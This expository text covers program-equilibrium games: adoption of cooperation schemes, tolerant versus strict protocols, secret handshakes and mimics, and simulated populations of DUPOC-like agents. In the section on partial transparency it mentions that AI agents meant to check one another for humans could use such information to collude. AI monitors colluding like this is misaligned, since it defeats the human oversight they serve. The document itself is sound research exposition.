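Economists have studied the same problem in markets for products that work together. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when information is incomplete, but not when firms have complete information and identical preferences.

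The adoption model shows why uncertainty might have this effect. Suppose everyone uses A, and B would be better by 0.05 per encounter. A developer who switches to B alone earns 1.05 instead of 3 until others follow. If all developers knew that the rest preferred B and would follow, they could switch safely. A developer who isn't sure risks losing 1.95 per encounter to gain 0.05. A dual program in an all-A population loses only 0.09, but it keeps losing that amount until other developers move.

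Developers could also coordinate directly. In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner compare standards committees, where participants negotiate before making irrevocable choices, with market leadership, where one participant chooses first and others follow. The large developer in the last example is a market leader. A committee would give the B-only developers a say before they wrote their programs.

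A dual program resembles a converter, a device that makes two incompatible technologies work together. Farrell and Saloner (1992) found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that converters can make matters worse. Both outcomes are possible in the adoption model. With 60% A-only and 40% B-only programs, the average payoff is 2.04. If all of A's developers add support for B, it rises to 2.946, which is much better than a lasting split but slightly worse than the 3 that everyone would earn with a single scheme. Dual support is therefore harmful only if it delays an agreement that developers would otherwise have reached soon.

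They also found that the sole supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. In a program game, the owner of scheme A could do this by changing its program's text with every release, which would break any recognizer that compares text. Suppose A-only programs make up 30% of the population, so that B's developers add a recognizer for A only if *k* is below 0.60. If the updates raised *k* above 0.60, B's developers would have to adopt A outright or go without the cooperation of A's users. The owner would also lose their cooperation in the meantime, so this tactic makes sense only if it expects them to adopt A.

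### The dispute over tolerant protocols

Internet protocol designers face a related choice. They have argued for decades about how much deviation a program should accept from the programs it communicates with. The 1980 Internet Protocol specification, edited by Jon Postel, advised that an implementation should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Many engineers credit this advice, known as the robustness principle, with much of the Internet's success.

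Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that silently accepting faulty messages does damage over time. The developer who caused the fault has no reason to fix it, so it spreads until every new program has to accommodate it. The accumulated workarounds make programs harder to maintain.

Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The specification lets a client list its optional features in any order, but some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last item on the list was empty, so client developers had to make sure it never was. Similarly, if a popular recognizer in program games rejected any program ending in a blank line, other developers would delete that line from their programs, and the mistake would become an unwritten rule.

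Thomson and Schinazi conclude from experience with widely used protocols that two situations are stable. If most programs are strict, new programs have to follow the specification to work at all. If most are tolerant, new programs have to tolerate the same faults that existing ones do.

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of programs follow a scheme incorrectly, and that accepting them requires a workaround that lowers an agent's payoff by 0.09 per encounter. A newcomer that rejects them loses 0.20 per encounter on average, so it will add the workaround. A faulty program loses 2 per encounter if everyone rejects it, 1 if half do and nothing if nobody does, so its developer will fix it only if enough others reject it. A developer who runs 1% of all agents has little influence on that decision, because rejecting the faulty program lowers its payoff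 by only 0.02 per encounter.

For this reason, Thomson and Schinazi recommend strictness only under certain conditions. Strict programs must be common enough that new programs meet them early. Errors must reach someone who can correct them, preferably with an explanation, and the specification must clearly support the strict reading. Developers must be able to update their programs. An agent that defects against a faulty counterpart meets few of these conditions, since the other developer may never learn which test failed. The agent could return the reason along with its action, but no standards body has specified DUPOC or CIMCIC, so developers could still disagree about whose program was at fault.

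The criticism doesn't apply equally to every broad program. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish between tolerating unexpected input and designing a protocol that explicitly allows several forms, with exact rules for each. A separate recognizer for a documented scheme is of the second kind, because its developer knows precisely what it accepts. Loosening a recognizer to accept programs that almost follow a scheme is more dangerous. It raises *h*, the chance of mutual acceptance, but also removes the pressure on those programs' developers to correct them.

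Early programs have the most influence, because later developers test their own programs against whatever is already in use. The first developers to support a scheme therefore have more reason to be strict than those who add it after faulty versions have become common.

The Internet Architecture Board published the document with broad but not unanimous approval, because some engineers doubted that its guidance applies in all situations. Thomson and Schinazi's text replaced a draft labeled "postel-was-wrong". They acknowledge that strictness can exclude too many programs and split a protocol into versions that no longer work together, which may do more harm than the faults would have.

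### Secret handshakes and their imitators

An agent that recognizes a scheme rewards programs that use it, but it may also reward programs that only imitate it. Evolutionary game theorists have studied how signals spread through a population and how imitators then exploit them.

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considers games that have several evolutionarily stable strategies. Once such a strategy is common, no rare alternative can displace it, even if everyone would do better with a different one. Suppose two players each choose X or Y, and both earn 1 if they choose X, 3 if they choose Y, and nothing if they differ. In a population that always chooses X, a lone player who chooses Y earns nothing. Robson introduces a mutant that carries a costless signal and looks for it in others. It chooses Y with fellow signalers and X with everyone else, a strategy that became known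 as the secret handshake. If a fraction *s* of the population carries the signal, mutants average 1 + 2*s* while the others earn 1, so the mutants spread from any starting share.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike in the game with X and Y, agents can exploit the handshake by sending the signal and then defecting. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya consider mutants that send a signal that lowers their payoff, cooperate with others who send it, and defect against the rest. These mutants can invade a population of defectors, but mutants that send the signal and defect can then invade them. Wiseman and Yilankaya show that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time, even as the probability of new mutations approaches zero.

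With the usual payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection) and a signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 0.03, defectors earn 1 and handshakers earn 1 + 2*s* − 0.03, where *s* is the handshakers' share of the population. Handshakers therefore spread only if their share is already above 1.5%. A new scheme whose inspections lower its users' payoffs also needs a minimum share before it can spread, so its first developer might release several agents at once or persuade other developers to adopt it.

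Mimics can then take over only if *f*, the chance that a mimic passes the test, is above 2/3. In a population of handshakers, a mimic earns 4 when it passes and 1 when it fails, for an average of 1 + 3*f*, while handshakers earn 3. Handshakers therefore earn more than mimics if the test stops just over a third of mimics. Such a test doesn't eliminate mimics, because a developer who intends to defect anyway earns more with a mimic than with a plain DefectBot.

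The same calculation shows how a new recognizer changes other developers' incentives. If a developer who runs a fraction *m* of all agents supports a scheme, its genuine users gain 2*m* per encounter and mimics gain 3*fm*. For the large developer with 40% of agents and *f* at 0.2, genuine users gain 0.80 and mimics gain 0.24. If *f* were close to 1, as it can be for tests that examine only part of the code, mimics would gain more than genuine users.

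DUPOC and CwC are handshakes that a mimic can't fake, provided that DUPOC's proof system is sound. This makes program games unusually favorable to cooperation. Heller and Mohlin (2015) studied agents with limited information about a partner's overall behavior, and found that defection is evolutionarily stable however much of this behavior they observe. But in a program game with free inspection, DUPOC can invade a population of DefectBots, because it earns the same as they do against defectors and more against its own copies.

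### Simulated populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues tested which programs survive when the more successful ones spread. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which are the usual payoffs with one unit subtracted from each, so every comparison stays the same. Their main population contains DUPOC, CUPOD and six simpler programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
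| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its counterpart would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its counterpart would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its counterpart would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the counterpart would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |

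They first calculated every equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. The equilibria form three groups:

| Programs in use | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC, alone or with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 100% | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 61% | 1.5 |
| DefectBot, alone or with up to one third OBot | 0% | 0 |

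DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9 in all of them. This minimum follows from the payoffs. Let *u* be the share of CooperateBot and *w* the share of TitForTatBot, with DUPOC making up the rest.

1. DefectBot would earn 3*u*, because only CooperateBot cooperates with it. To keep it out, 3*u* can't exceed 2, so *u* is at most 2/3.
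2. OBot would earn 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC. To keep it out, 2*u* + 3*w* can't exceed 2, so *w* is at most 2(1 − *u*)/3.
3. DUPOC's share is 1 − *u* − *w*, which is therefore at least (1 − *u*)/3. With *u* at 2/3, this is 1/9.

DUPOC thus protects programs that can't protect themselves. A fairly small share of it is enough to make exploitation unprofitable for the whole population.

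Duclaux and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to 1,000 random starting populations to see which equilibrium each would reach. All of them reached full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. It coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 runs and was the sole survivor in only eight.

This coexistence differs from the contest between A and B, where one scheme eliminates the other. DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all cooperate with each other, so they earn the same however common each one is. Schemes that accept each other can therefore coexist without any developer adding dual support. None of the eight programs compares its counterpart's text, and the population contains no equivalent of two rival versions of CwC. The experiment tests whether cooperation can beat defection,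 so it gives no evidence about which of two incompatible cooperative schemes would win.

The result mostly holds when the set of programs changes. Without CUPOD, every population still reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also added two "trolls", one of which defects only against DUPOC's exact text and cooperates with everyone else, even DefectBot. With both present, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. Adding CIMCIC and its mirror image brought the figure back to 100%.

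Populations that appear stuck at defection may just be changing very slowly. When DUPOC is rare among defectors, it gains only from meeting its own copies, so its growth rate is about twice its share of the population. Starting from one program in a billion, DUPOC would need around 500 million units of time to become common, while the longest simulations ran for a billion units.

Two of the pairings, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot, depend on the open question about proof length. The main results assume that DUPOC's proofs don't fit within its budget. If they do fit, both pairs cooperate, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues describe the fully cooperative group of equilibria as unchanged in that case, but their payoffs imply that some mixes in the group would no longer be stable. If two thirds of the population were CooperateBot and one third DUPOC,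 EBot would earn 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 2.67, while the other two earned 2. Unguarded cooperators therefore survive only if nobody has written a program that exploits them and still gets DUPOC to cooperate. PrudentBot, which wasn't in the population, is meant to do this.

### What an inspection cost would change

In these simulations, searching for a proof doesn't lower an agent's payoff. If it did, even slightly, DUPOC would score a little less than CooperateBot in a fully cooperative population, because CooperateBot doesn't search. DUPOC's share of the population would then slowly shrink, and no fully cooperative equilibrium would remain, since each of them requires DUPOC.

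Suppose a population contains only CooperateBot, DUPOC and DefectBot, and inspection reduces DUPOC's payoff by 0.03 per encounter. All three get a payoff of 1.91 when their shares are about 64%, 33% and 3%. Defectors are then just common enough for the benefit of inspection to offset that reduction, as in the trust game between Alice and Bobble. But under replicator dynamics, the population doesn't settle at these shares. Defectors become rare, CooperateBot replaces DUPOC, defectors return to exploit CooperateBot, and DUPOC recovers. Each swing is larger than the last. Eventually DUPOC falls below the 1.5% share it needs to grow among defectors, and DefectBot takes over.

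This version leaves out new entrants, and a small but steady flow of new defectors might prevent the collapse by keeping inspection worthwhile. It still shows that the finding of universal cooperation depends on free inspection. A developer who drops a recognizer because every recent counterpart has cooperated saves a little but weakens the protection that keeps those counterparts cooperative.

### When programs know less about each other

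Programs may also have to act without seeing each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their experiment with programs that receive only a belief about which of the eight programs they face, given as a probability for each. They study this case because AI agents that are supposed to check each other on behalf of humans could use such information to collude instead.

The belief favors programs similar to the actual counterpart. In one version, similar programs are those that act alike against the eight programs. In the other, they are those with similar code, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. The transparency level is the fraction of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the belief removes, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

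All programs in a population share the same caution parameter, α, which is the probability of facing an acceptable counterpart that each requires before it cooperates. For each α, there is a critical transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium first appears:

| Caution (α) | Critical transparency, similar behavior | Critical transparency, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
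| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shift from defection to cooperation is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behavior, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Eight equally likely programs represent three bits of uncertainty, and a transparency of 0.48 removes about 1.4 of them. The remaining uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among three equally likely programs.

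A developer who sets caution to 1 gets no cooperation unless transparency is full and programs can identify each other exactly. With any less transparency, the belief still gives some probability to every program, including DefectBot. For the usual payoffs, the break-even probability is one third, which is below every caution level in the table. Developers who set α much higher than that, perhaps because they would lose far more than one unit from a defection, also raise how much others must disclose before anyone cooperates.

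Below the critical level, nearly all populations end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of transparency in the version based on behavior, where populations cycle and mutual cooperation occurs about 20% of the time. The single threshold also depends on DUPOC's two disputed proofs not fitting within its budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears in between. In that case, a developer who disclosed slightly more about an agent could end up with less cooperation.
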